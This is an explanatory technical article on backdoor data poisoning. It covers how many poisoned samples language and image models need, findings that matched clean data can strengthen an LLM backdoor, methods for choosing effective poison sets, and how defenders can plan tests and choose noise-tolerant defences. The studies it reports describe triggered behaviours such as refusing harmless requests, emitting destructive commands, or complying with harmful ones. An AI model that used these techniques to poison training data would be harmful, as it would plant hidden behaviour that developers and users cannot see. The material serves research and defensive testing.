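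Clean training after the attack slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia over at least 1,700 more steps. The speed depended on how the poisoned samples had been arranged, but three arrangements were too few to show a pattern. In another run, the poisoned model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger, but with clean training this side effect faded faster than the backdoor. A backdoor planted early may therefore be harder to notice by accident. Whether it survives safety training is a separate question.

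### How weak is the effect of dataset size?

Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their results with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a simple equation instead of starting from a chosen one. For the German trigger in GPT-3.5-turbo, with $n$ training samples and $m$ poisoned ones, it found

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

As $m$ grows, the exponent $0.9^m$ shrinks towards zero and ASR approaches 100%. Taking logarithms twice gives the poison count for a chosen ASR:

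$$m = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/\text{ASR})}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

Dataset size appears in the formula only inside a logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For 80% ASR, the formula gives 32 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000, 35 in a set of 10,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000.

These counts are lower than the measured 50 to 90. Rounding may explain much of the gap, because 0.94 also rounds to 0.9 and would give 54 to 63. Whatever that number is, a hundred times more data raises the required count by about 17%. The formula for Llama gives about 11%, and the one for Pythia doesn't include dataset size.

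The formulas only summarize the data. Souly and colleagues warn that many equations fit about equally well, and that a slightly different set of runs or permitted operations could produce another one. The formulas show how small the effect was between 1,000 and 100,000 samples, but they are not useful for predicting the count in a set of 50 or a billion.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

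In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned samples that do almost nothing alone can plant a strong backdoor once clean data is added, even though this lowers the share of poisoned samples.

Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't visibly contain it. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

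Longer training doesn't explain the difference. When the model trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as on the largest mixture, it still never used German. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, it used German at most 4% of the time.

In another experiment, the poisoned samples showed Michael asking for the name of a bird and getting one from an 1838 book that is no longer in use. In the clean samples, other users got names from the same book that are still in use. Clarke and colleagues then tested whether the model answered unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century.

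| Experiment | Poisoned samples | Clean samples added | Success with trigger, before | Success with trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German from number lists (Qwen3-8B) | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona from bird names (Qwen3-8B) | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Patched digits classified as 7 | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The persona figures are probably too high, because another language model judged the answers. A person rechecked 220 answers that this judge had counted as positive and found a consistent persona in only 55.5% of them. Those answers came from a second tested model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which gave similar results. Even if only half of the positive answers were genuine, the increase would still be large.

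A fourth experiment kept the dataset at 970 samples and replaced poisoned samples with clean ones. The poisoned samples showed a model gaming the way its work was scored, under a system prompt with instructions to do so. When all 970 samples were poisoned, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When 194 samples (20%) were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%.

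### Mislabeled digits

The digit experiment is the closest to an ordinary dirty-label attack. Clarke and colleagues first trained a small network on correctly labeled MNIST digits. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner, all labeled 7, along with 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. Half of these 2,000 images had a patch in the left corner instead, so the network couldn't just learn that any patch means 7.

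The network could fit the poisoned data by learning to classify either patched images or the digits 0 to 4 as 7. Without clean examples of those digits, it mostly learned the second rule. It classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7, but only 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 ruled out the second explanation. The network then classified 60.5% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7, although it had never seen these digits with the patch. Without the patch, it did so at most 0.3% of the time. Adding the same number of correctly labeled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead reduced the success rate to 6.2%, so the kind of clean data mattered, not only the amount.

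All these runs had 1,500 training steps, so the network saw each poisoned image about 38 times without the extra clean digits and about 8 times with them. The backdoor was still stronger with the extra digits.

The network almost always classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7, with or without the added data. A tester who measured ASR only on the poisoned classes would have found a strong "backdoor" in both cases. The tester would have to run the same images without the patch to see that the first network had learned to mislabel whole classes, while the second had learned to respond to the trigger.

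### The regression model step by step

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship while penalising large weights. Each poisoned sample contains both a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and a trigger, such as the name Michael. The model attributes part of the trait, $b_{\text{task}}$, to the task and part, $b_{\text{trig}}$, to the trigger. On a poisoned sample, the two should add up to 1, the full strength of the trait.

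With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean samples, and leaving out random errors, the model minimises

$$n_p\,(1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on poisoned samples, and the second is the error on clean samples, which contain the task but no trait. The number $q$ is 1 if the clean task is identical to the poisoned one and 0 if it is unrelated. The last two terms are the penalties. A task fills the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is only a name, so attributing the trait to the task takes a smaller change in the weights than attributing it to the trigger. This makes $a$ much smaller than $c$.

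1. Call the unexplained part of the trait $g = 1-b_{\text{task}}-b_{\text{trig}}$. At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives $c\,b_{\text{trig}} = n_p\,g$ and $(a+q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = n_p\,g$.
2. Expressed through the trigger's part, these become $g = c\,b_{\text{trig}}/n_p$ and $b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}}/(a+q\,n_c)$.
3. The three parts $b_{\text{trig}}$, $b_{\text{task}}$ and $g$ add up to 1. Substituting step 2 and solving for the trigger's part gives

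$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

An ordinary chat with Michael contains the trigger but not the number task, so the trait appears only as strongly as $b_{\text{trig}}$. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, the formula gives:

| Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Similarity $q$ | Strength of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
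| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 1 | 25% |

Adding more poisoned samples doesn't help on its own, because the model still associates nearly all of the trait with the task. Clean samples of the same kind act like an extra penalty on that association. Most of their benefit comes early, and the number of poisoned samples sets the upper limit, which is 77% for 5,000 and 25% for 500.

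If the dataset size is fixed, the formula predicts the strongest backdoor at an intermediate poisoning rate, which is 50% when $q=1$ and lower when the clean task differs. In the German experiment with 30,000 samples, average success was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the samples were poisoned. A repeat with newly generated data gave 36.7% success at that rate and peaked at a poisoning rate of 35%, so the exact peak is uncertain.

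The model wrongly predicts that poison alone never works. When Gemma-3-4b-it was trained only on poisoned samples, the German trigger worked in 26% of answers with 50,000 samples and 100% with 200,000, measured at each run's best epoch. The model also wrongly predicts that more clean data never weakens a backdoor. It can do so when there are few poisoned samples.

### The conditions for this effect

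The poisoned samples need a trigger that the clean samples lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the number lists, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tested, including some that had been above 90%.

The clean data should closely match the poison but show neither the trigger nor the trait. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions reduced German answers from 34% to 0%, and replacing half of them reduced German answers to between 10% and 28%. The match doesn't always have to be close. In the experiment on gaming scores, mixing the poison with general instructions from the Alpaca dataset still produced 9.7% misaligned answers, compared with 6.7% for poison alone and 15.7% for poison mixed with closely matched data.

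The training set must also contain enough poison, but not so much that the poison works alone. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists, a little from 500, and the trigger quite reliably from 1,500. The effect also occurs only if the poison by itself teaches the wrong rule or none. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data did not strengthen the effect of a dataset of risky financial advice, which already made the model misaligned on its own.

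The training method matters too. The German experiment failed with plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the same learning rate to all weights, and worked with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight. Most runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Clarke and colleagues instead trained all the weights of Gemma-3-4b-it, the model learned the trigger in all nine runs but later lost it in six.

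### Where the count stops being constant

The results are easier to reconcile if clean data have two effects. They dilute the poison, and they help the model learn that the attacker's answer goes with the trigger rather than the task. Once a dataset has enough clean samples for the model to learn this distinction, adding more does little to teach it.

Souly and colleagues' datasets probably had enough contrasting clean data from the start. Even the smallest set for GPT-3.5-turbo contained 910 questions in the same format with English answers, alongside 90 poisoned samples. In the Llama experiment, every poisoned sample came with a refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. In ordinary image datasets, the original pictures provide the contrast. The experiments therefore seem to show that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly constant when the poison is mixed evenly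 with clean data that already provide contrast and the attack is well above its threshold.

Near the threshold, dilution can still defeat an attack. With 500 poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B twice for each amount of clean data and recorded each run's highest rate of German answers:

| Clean lists | Poisoned lists per batch of 128, on average | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
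| 25,000 | 2.51 | 10% and 24% |
| 50,000 | 1.27 | 16% and 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0% and 6% |
| 200,000 | 0.32 | 0% and 2% |

With 1,500 poisoned lists, the rate stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists. In the digit experiment, the success rate with 50 poisoned images also fell, from 13.0% to 9.3%, as the number of clean digits increased from 5,000 to 9,000.

The decline in the table starts when a batch contains fewer than one poisoned list on average, but this isn't a general limit. Carlini and Terzis' attack with 75 poisoned images in a million still worked with batches of 1,024, when only about one batch in 13 contained a poisoned image. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the German attack also kept working at about half a poisoned list per batch. A number list that contains no German is very weak evidence for speaking German, while a bright patch with a wrong caption is strong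 evidence. Attacks with weaker evidence per sample seem likely to need poisoned samples more often, though nobody has varied the strength of the evidence and the batch size together.

Some training methods may also depend more on the share of poisoned samples. Models can be trained on human preferences, which are people's choices of the better of two answers. In 2023 work by Rando and Tramèr, cited by Clarke and colleagues, a backdoor meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the preferences were poisoned.

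### Compare count and rate in a training run

A small grid is enough to check which pattern a particular setup follows.

1. Choose poison counts on both sides of the expected threshold, such as 25, 50, 100 and 200. If every count gives an ASR near 100%, the test can't detect dilution.
2. Combine each count with at least three amounts of clean data, for example 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, and keep the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs fixed.
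3. Repeat a few combinations with the same number of training *steps*, so that extra training doesn't pass for an effect of clean data.
4. Add one run with the poisoned samples alone and one with unrelated clean data. If the backdoor appears only with clean data of the same kind, contrast matters in this setup.
5. Plot ASR once against the count and once against the rate. The curves for different dataset sizes should lie close together on whichever plot has the better predictor.

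Testing suspicious samples in isolation can be misleading. A model trained only on the 5,000 number lists would have shown no German in any test, but the same lists produced a backdoor in the model trained on the mixture.

### A small dataset doesn't lower the count

There is little evidence that a smaller dataset needs far fewer poisoned samples, even though each one makes up a larger share of the data. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples whether the set had 1,000 samples or 100,000, and the fitted formula implies that the smaller set needs only about 14% fewer. In Li and Liu's experiment, 200 poisoned digits worked better among 4,000 images than among 2,000. A small set may also have too few clean samples to teach the model to give the attacker's answer only when the trigger is present.

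The share of the dataset that the attacker must control does shrink as the dataset grows. Ninety poisoned samples are 9% of a set of 1,000, so a careful reader could find some by checking a few dozen samples at random. In a set of 100,000, the same 90 samples are only 0.09%.

Trainers often make up for scarce data with more epochs, and some raise the learning rate. Either change could reduce the number of poisoned samples needed, as the learning-rate tests on GPT-3.5-turbo suggest, but the reduction would come from the training settings, not the size of the dataset. The number needed also depends on how strong each sample is, with the one-poison theorem as the extreme case, so two poison sets of the same size can give quite different results.

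## Assess a training set of a few to a few thousand samples

When training data are scarce, whether a backdoor attack succeeds depends heavily on which samples the attacker poisons and on chance during training. On one language model, attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80% across sets with the same number of poisoned samples. A few failed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a small training set is safe.

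### Three ways to have little data

A network *trained from scratch* on a small set has to learn every feature from it. A bright patch is probably easier to learn from few examples than the shape of an object, which would help the attacker. But the network can also memorize the poisoned images one by one, as Li and Liu's network may have done with their smallest set of digits. There seem to be no published backdoor experiments on networks trained from scratch on only a few hundred real images, so predictions for this case are the least certain.

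*Fine-tuning a pretrained model* starts from useful features, so a few dozen samples can be enough to teach a new task. A language model can already distinguish phrases, so the attacker only has to link one to the target label. Overfitting is still a risk, because a model with hundreds of millions of parameters can easily memorize 32 sentences.

*Few-shot learning* is the task of recognizing new classes from a handful of labelled examples of each. A network first trains on a large collection of other classes. The user then provides a support set, such as five images from each of five new classes. Some methods train a small classifier on the network's features, while others just compare each new image with the examples. An attacker who can alter only the support set must rely on features the network learned from clean data.

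Small training sets also give the model fewer updates per epoch. At a batch size of 32, one epoch takes 1,563 updates with 50,000 samples, 32 updates with 1,000 samples and a single update with 32 samples, so people usually train on small sets for more epochs.

Poisoned samples are easier to spot in a small set. A reviewer can look at all 25 images in a support set of five classes, where one mislabeled image per class makes up a fifth of the data. If nine of 1,009 samples are poisoned, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 61% chance of seeing at least one, but may not recognize it as poisoned.

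### Why ordinary attacks struggle with 25 images

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, tested seven existing attacks on miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Each task had five classes with five training images each. They averaged the results over 600 random tasks and repeated the whole test five times.

The table shows five of the attacks and a new one that Liu and colleagues designed for this setting. The first method trains a new classifier on the network's features. The second, ProtoNet, only compares features and doesn't train on the support set.

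| Attack | New classifier: ASR | New classifier: clean accuracy | ProtoNet: ASR | ProtoNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2% | 71.4% | 17.3% | 69.9% |
| BadNets (small patch) | 36.2% | 64.4% | 20.6% | 49.9% |
| Blended (faint pattern) | 52.3% | 62.9% | 21.1% | 50.5% |
| Refool (reflection) | 69.8% | 65.3% | 17.1% | 51.1% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 59.7% | 46.2% | 20.7% | 26.3% |
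| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 14.5% | 55.1% | – | – |
| New attack | 89.1% | 65.5% | 60.1% | 61.6% |

The ASRs without an attack are close to 20%, probably because the five-class test included images from the target class. This is the baseline for all the other ASRs. On ProtoNet, none of the five older attacks had an ASR more than four points above it.

Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to overfitting. The pretrained network produces nearly the same features for an image with or without an ordinary trigger, and a classifier trained on 25 examples can't learn to separate the two. With few poisoned images, the classifier fits the natural features and doesn't learn the trigger, while with more, it learns the trigger but gets worse at the real task. Clean-label attacks are even more limited because they can poison only the five images of the target class.

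Some older attacks still partly worked. With the new classifier, Refool reached an ASR of 69.8% and had almost the same clean accuracy as the new attack. Another older attack reached 77.1% on MAML, a method that trains a network to adapt in a few steps. But reviewers could easily spot most of these attacks, because a wrong label or a repeated pattern stands out in such a small support set.

### An attack that works with one image per class

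The new attack avoids the overfitting problem by choosing a trigger that changes the network's features as much as possible. It also hides the trigger until test time. During training, every support image keeps its correct label and gets a faint distortion, which moves images of the target class towards the trigger's features and all other images away from them.

With one image per class, this attack reached an ASR of 77.1%. The ASR rose with more images and levelled off above 15 per class. Even in the "one-shot" case, the attacker altered all five images in the support set, so the result doesn't show that one poisoned image was enough. The poisoning rate was 100% at every size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from that of the poisoning rate.

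The backdoor also survived further training. After ten epochs on the original, unaltered support images, ASR was still above 80%. On clean images from another dataset, ASR dropped sharply in the first epoch but was 77.5% after ten. The trigger was designed around the pretrained features, which brief fine-tuning may not change much. Defences that depend on a small reserve of clean data may therefore fail to remove such a backdoor.

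The attacker in these tests had a copy of the victim's pretrained network and knew which learning method the victim would use. That is plausible when the victim downloads a public model, but assuming the attacker can alter the whole support set is a strong assumption. Liu and colleagues call the one-image case unlikely in practice.

### Few poisoned samples in an ordinary dataset

*Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022) uses "few-shot" to mean that few images are *poisoned*, although the training set has about 8,000 photographs of trucks and deer. Hayase and Oh approximate the network's training with a neural tangent kernel, a formula for predicting how adding a sample would change the trained model's answers. They can then optimize the poisoned images without retraining the network after every change.

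| Poisoned images | ASR, random images with the trigger | ASR, optimized images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 72.1% |
| 30 | 49.6% | 90.7% |
| 300 | 89.3% | Not reported |

The attack success rate without poisoning was 5.5%. To reach 90%, the optimized attack needed about a tenth as many poisoned images as random selection. This is strong evidence that the choice of poisoned samples matters, but not that small datasets are easier to attack. An attacker who can optimize the poisoned images may succeed with a number that would be harmless if the images were random.

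### Where the figure of six poisoned samples comes from

Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples* reports that an attack called ProAttack needed as few as six poisoned samples in some cases. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2023) published the original results in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack*.

In ProAttack, the trigger is the wording of a prompt. Some training samples of the target class have one prompt, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?", while all other samples have a differently worded one. The labels are correct and the text looks natural. A model can learn to associate the first wording with the target label.

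Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on sets of 32 to 96 samples. All four are small by current standards. With six poisoned samples, ASR was:

| Dataset (training samples) | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews (32) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 100% | 96.2% |
| OLID, offensive language (48) | 77.8% | 34.3% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| CoLA, grammar (32) | 91.5% | 59.8% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
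| MR, film reviews (32) | 90.4% | 82.0% | 99.8% | 63.8% |
| TREC, question types (96) | 99.3% | 99.5% | 48.3% | 95.4% |

Six poisoned samples gave an ASR above 95% in ten of the 20 combinations. The study's text reports more than 95% for GPT-Neo on SST-2, OLID, MR and TREC, but its results show 63.8% on MR. The statement would be correct with CoLA in place of MR, so the text may list MR by mistake.

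Some of the high ASRs may not reflect a backdoor. XLNet had an ASR of 100% on SST-2, but its clean accuracy was only 56%, little better than guessing between two classes. If all its errors came from putting non-target reviews in the target class, it misclassified about 88% of non-target reviews without the trigger, so the trigger might add only 12 points. The same calculation for GPT-Neo, with a clean accuracy of 76%, attributes at least 47 points to the trigger, which is much better evidence of a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues don't report the ASR of an unpoisoned model in these tests, so more exact estimates aren't possible.

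The results are also erratic. With 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 poisoned samples on OLID, RoBERTa's ASR was 44%, 41%, 34%, 68% and 91%. Zhao and colleagues report the spread between runs for their large datasets but not for these small ones. Their main few-shot results, with ASRs mostly above 90%, use the poison count that worked best for each model and dataset, so an attacker who can't test the victim's setup in advance would probably do worse.

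Most of these datasets have only 16 samples per class, so six poisoned samples make up more than a third of the target class. The number doesn't apply to larger sets or other triggers. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) found that a clean-label attack on FLAN-T5-small, another small language model, needed a poisoning rate of at least 5%. Since the study equates 0.2% with roughly seven samples, 5% would be around 175.

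### Equal poison counts, very different results

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of poisoned samples matters when everything else stays the same. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a small clean dataset plus two to five poisoned samples drawn from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates. Within each experiment, they fixed the trigger, the attacker's answer and the number of poisoned samples.

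They compared random poison sets with sets chosen using a prediction model. They trained the model on the results of several hundred fine-tuning runs to predict which combinations of samples were likely to work, then tested the most promising ones in further runs.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned samples | Clean samples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Chosen set |
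|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 4 | 200 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Outputs a destructive command | 5 | 100 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agrees to harmful requests | 2 | 100 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

The "best" random set is the one with the lowest loss on triggered validation prompts, so another random set could have had a slightly higher ASR.

The pattern was similar with larger datasets of 900 to about 1,000 clean samples and five or nine poisoned ones. Random sets averaged 20%, 29% and 34% in the three experiments, while the chosen sets reached 80%, 69% and 58%.

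The average ASR over random sets is what an attacker can expect from picking samples blindly and never testing them. In the refusal experiment, 82% of random sets had an ASR of zero. Since the average was 4%, the remaining 18% must have averaged about 22%, and a few did much better. An attacker who tests sets needs only one good one. But testing random sets finds better ones slowly, because there are about 27 billion ways to choose four samples from 900.

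A sample's effect also depends on the other samples in the set, which individual tests miss. When Muhamed and colleagues built a refusal set by adding the best available sample at each step, ASR was 0% with two samples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single sample gave 0%, and the four individually strongest samples gave 49%. The best set covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. Perhaps varied requests make the model less likely to associate refusal with a topic instead of the trigger.

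These experiments deliberately used the smallest poison counts that had a noticeable effect. The choice of samples probably matters most at such low counts, because a single sample can determine whether the attack works. With many more poisoned samples, most random sets may work, so the choice should matter less.

To choose a strong set, the attacker also needs hundreds of test runs on a similar model, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $75 to $150. They also tested sets chosen for Llama on nine other models. The best of ten chosen sets beat the best of ten random ones on six models in the refusal and harmful-request experiments, but on only four in the command experiment. So an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model loses part of the advantage of choosing a set.

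### The same poison can fail on another run

The same poison set can give different results when only the random seed changes. The seed determines the starting values of new parameters, the order of the training samples and other random choices.

Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems*, attacked a network that interprets spoken commands. They used a short car horn as the trigger to make the network interpret "activate" as "deactivate". The dataset was not small, at about 30,000 recordings, but the attacker poisoned only 1.5% of the eligible ones. One run reached an attack success rate of 99.3%, the figure in the abstract, but ten runs with different seeds averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points.

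Li Xinyuan and colleagues repeated that attack because it was their best result at a low poisoning rate. A result picked this way is likely to be partly luck, and the lower average fits that explanation. At a 10% poisoning rate, the ten runs averaged 93.5% with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and the worst run still reached 87.9%.

Single runs can therefore produce misleading trends. When the horn sounded at a random point in the recording, ASR was 94.7% with 10% of eligible samples poisoned and 6.0% with 20%. There is no obvious reason why poisoning twice as many samples would make the attack fail, so chance is a more likely explanation.

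The training method can also change a test's conclusion. Muhamed and colleagues made their results repeatable by using full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole dataset. When they doubled the clean data and kept the chosen poison sets, ASR fell to 0%. With ordinary small batches and the same data, ASR reached up to 71% on some seeds. A tester who used only full-batch training would have wrongly concluded that the extra clean data stopped the attack.

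Label noise on the poisoned samples adds another source of chance, which matters most when there are few of them.

### How many runs before reporting that an attack failed

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model on 1,000 clean samples and wants to know whether nine poisoned ones could plant a backdoor. It counts an attack as successful if the model's ASR is at least 20 points higher than an unpoisoned model's.

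Let $\alpha$ be the share of possible poison sets that can work, and let $q$ be the chance that such a set succeeds in a single training run. If every run uses a new random poison set and a new seed, each run succeeds with probability $\alpha q$. The chance that all $N$ runs fail is $(1-\alpha q)^N$. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the tester needs

$$N \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha q)}$$

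| Share of poison sets that can work | Runs needed if they work on every seed | Runs needed if they work on half of seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 16 | 32 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The first row uses the share of random refusal sets with an ASR above zero, which overestimates the share that would reach 20 points.

For a fixed number of runs, trying many poison sets once each is more likely to reveal an attack than trying a few sets many times. If 5% of sets can work and each of those succeeds on half of seeds, 60 sets with one seed each have a 78% chance of revealing the attack. Twelve sets with five seeds each also take 60 runs but have a 45% chance.

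Repeated seeds are useful afterwards, for checking the most promising sets. A reasonable plan for the company would be:

1. Train five unpoisoned models with different seeds and measure their ASR. Use the same batch size, number of epochs and learning rate as in the real training run, here and in every later step.
2. Train 119 models, each with a new random set of nine poisoned samples and a new seed. Record the loss on the attacker's answer as well as ASR, because loss can show that one set came closer to working than another even if both have an ASR of zero.
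3. Take the five sets with the lowest loss and train each with ten new seeds. A set that works on half of seeds has only a 0.1% chance of failing all ten.
4. Measure ASR on fresh test inputs that played no part in choosing the five sets.

The whole plan takes 174 runs. Muhamed and colleagues needed about 40 minutes per run to train for 100 epochs on a dataset of similar size, using one H200 (a data-centre GPU). At that speed, the 174 runs would take about 116 hours. Training for only a few epochs, as is common in practice, would take much less time.

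If all 119 random sets fail, the company can report with 95% confidence that a random poison set of this size succeeds in less than about 2.5% of runs. If it ran only 20 sets and all failed, that limit would be 14%, and with five sets it would be 45%. Five repetitions are therefore far too few to show that an attack doesn't work, though they are enough to notice that results vary.

None of these limits applies to an attacker who chooses the samples carefully. There are around $10^{21}$ ways to pick nine samples from a pool of 900, so even if only one set in a billion works, about a trillion sets work. Testing against such an attacker requires searching for strong sets, as Muhamed and colleagues did. A tester who can't run that search could repeat step 2 with 20 or 30 random poisoned samples instead of nine. If the attack succeeds at those counts, a carefully chosen set of nine might succeed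 too, and the tester shouldn't report that nine are harmless. If it still fails, there is probably some safety margin, though Hayase and Oh's tenfold difference suggests that even 30 random samples may be too few to match nine optimized ones.

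## Choose a defence that tolerates noisy labels or scarce data

Methods that clean up accidental labelling errors can leave a backdoor in place, because they discard samples that are hard to learn, and triggered samples are often easy. Which defence works better depends on what the defender has besides the suspect dataset. One recent method stopped both strong and weak triggers using ten verified samples per class. A pretrained image network can expose many wrong labels without any verified samples. A defender with neither verified samples nor a pretrained network must rely on the model learning the trigger early in training, which is least certain when few samples are poisoned.

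### Why removing honest errors can keep the trigger

A common way to remove accidental label errors is to train a network briefly and keep only the samples with the lowest loss, which works because networks fit wrong labels last. In the earlier example of 50,000 images, with 500 poisoned samples and 20% symmetric noise on the rest, discarding the 10,000 images with the highest loss could remove nearly all of the roughly 9,900 accidental errors. But a network fits a strong trigger early, so the 500 triggered images stay, and their share of the data rises from 1% to 1.25%. Clean accuracy also improves, so the defender sees no sign that the poisoned images remain.

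Another approach keeps every sample and changes the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a sample's label, generalised cross-entropy is

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

Training then pushes $p$ up with weight $p^{\,q-1}$. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which pushes hardest on samples the model gets wrong. A larger $q$ reduces that emphasis.

| Loss | Weight on a sample with $p=10\%$ | Weight on a sample with $p=90\%$ |
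|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 10 | 1.1 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $q=0.7$ | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $q=1.5$ | 0.3 | 0.9 |

*Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) raises $q$ during training, usually to 1.5. The network learns quickly at first and later gives little weight to labels that still differ from its predictions. An extra term late in training lets those predictions override some labels. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, this loss gave 64.8% test accuracy, compared with 43.8% for cross-entropy and 61.9% for generalised cross-entropy.

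They also tested it against a backdoor with 100 poisoned images, or 0.2% of the training set. The local trigger covers a small part of the image, and the global one covers all of it. The table shows the average ASR over three runs.

| Dataset and trigger | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Dynamics-Aware Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, local | 99.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, global | 68.2% | 38.6% | 29.5% |
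| CIFAR-100, local | 96.1% | 98.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100, global | 49.4% | 29.5% | 17.0% |

The Dynamics-Aware Loss lowered clean accuracy by one to two points. It nearly eliminated the local trigger, but the global one still worked on 17% to 30% of images. Li and colleagues explain that a network learns such a rare trigger late, after the loss has begun to hinder the learning of new patterns. The same reasoning suggests that the method would fail against a common trigger. If a network has already learned the trigger by the time $q$ passes 1, the loss gives triggered samples more weight than hard ones.

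Cross-entropy training reached 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the other labels in this test were clean. The test supports using a noise-tolerant loss against rare triggers, but it doesn't show how the loss performs when the data contains both rare triggers and accidental label errors.

### Noise-tolerant losses inside older backdoor defences

Two older defences combine a noise-tolerant loss with another way of blocking the trigger. Neither needs verified samples.

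*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) first trains a network on the images without their labels. The network can't learn to link the trigger to the target label, so it gives a triggered 3 features similar to those of other 3s. The defence then freezes the layers that produce these features and trains only the final layers on the given labels. A triggered 3 labelled 7 now looks like an ordinary labelling error and should have a *high* loss. The defence keeps the labels on the half of the data with the lowest loss, removes them from the rest, and trains the whole network on both halves.

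They separate the halves using symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a multiple of $1-p$ to the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, their defence reduced the ASR of four attacks from at least 98% to below 2%, usually lowering clean accuracy by two to three points. Most of the protection came from learning features without labels. When they used ordinary supervised features instead, ASR was at least 98% again. With the features frozen, switching from cross-entropy to the symmetric loss reduced the ASR of a faint whole-image pattern from 12.2% to 6.2%, but that of a small patch only from 5.2% to 5.1%.

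Later tests were much less favourable. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) reports that the same defence left an ASR above 80% for four of six attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. Against the faint pattern, the defence placed only 42% of the poisoned images in the distrusted half, compared with the 50% expected from a random split. Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 10% of the data, twice the rate Huang and colleagues used for this attack. But Huang and colleagues reported success even at 20%, so the higher rate doesn't explain the difference, and its cause is unclear.

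In principle, the defence can tolerate accidental errors in up to about half of the labels, since it selects only half of the data as trusted. A small dataset is a bigger problem, because a network can't learn good features from a few hundred unlabelled images. A defender can check for failure by planting a known trigger in some images and counting how many of them end up in the trusted half.

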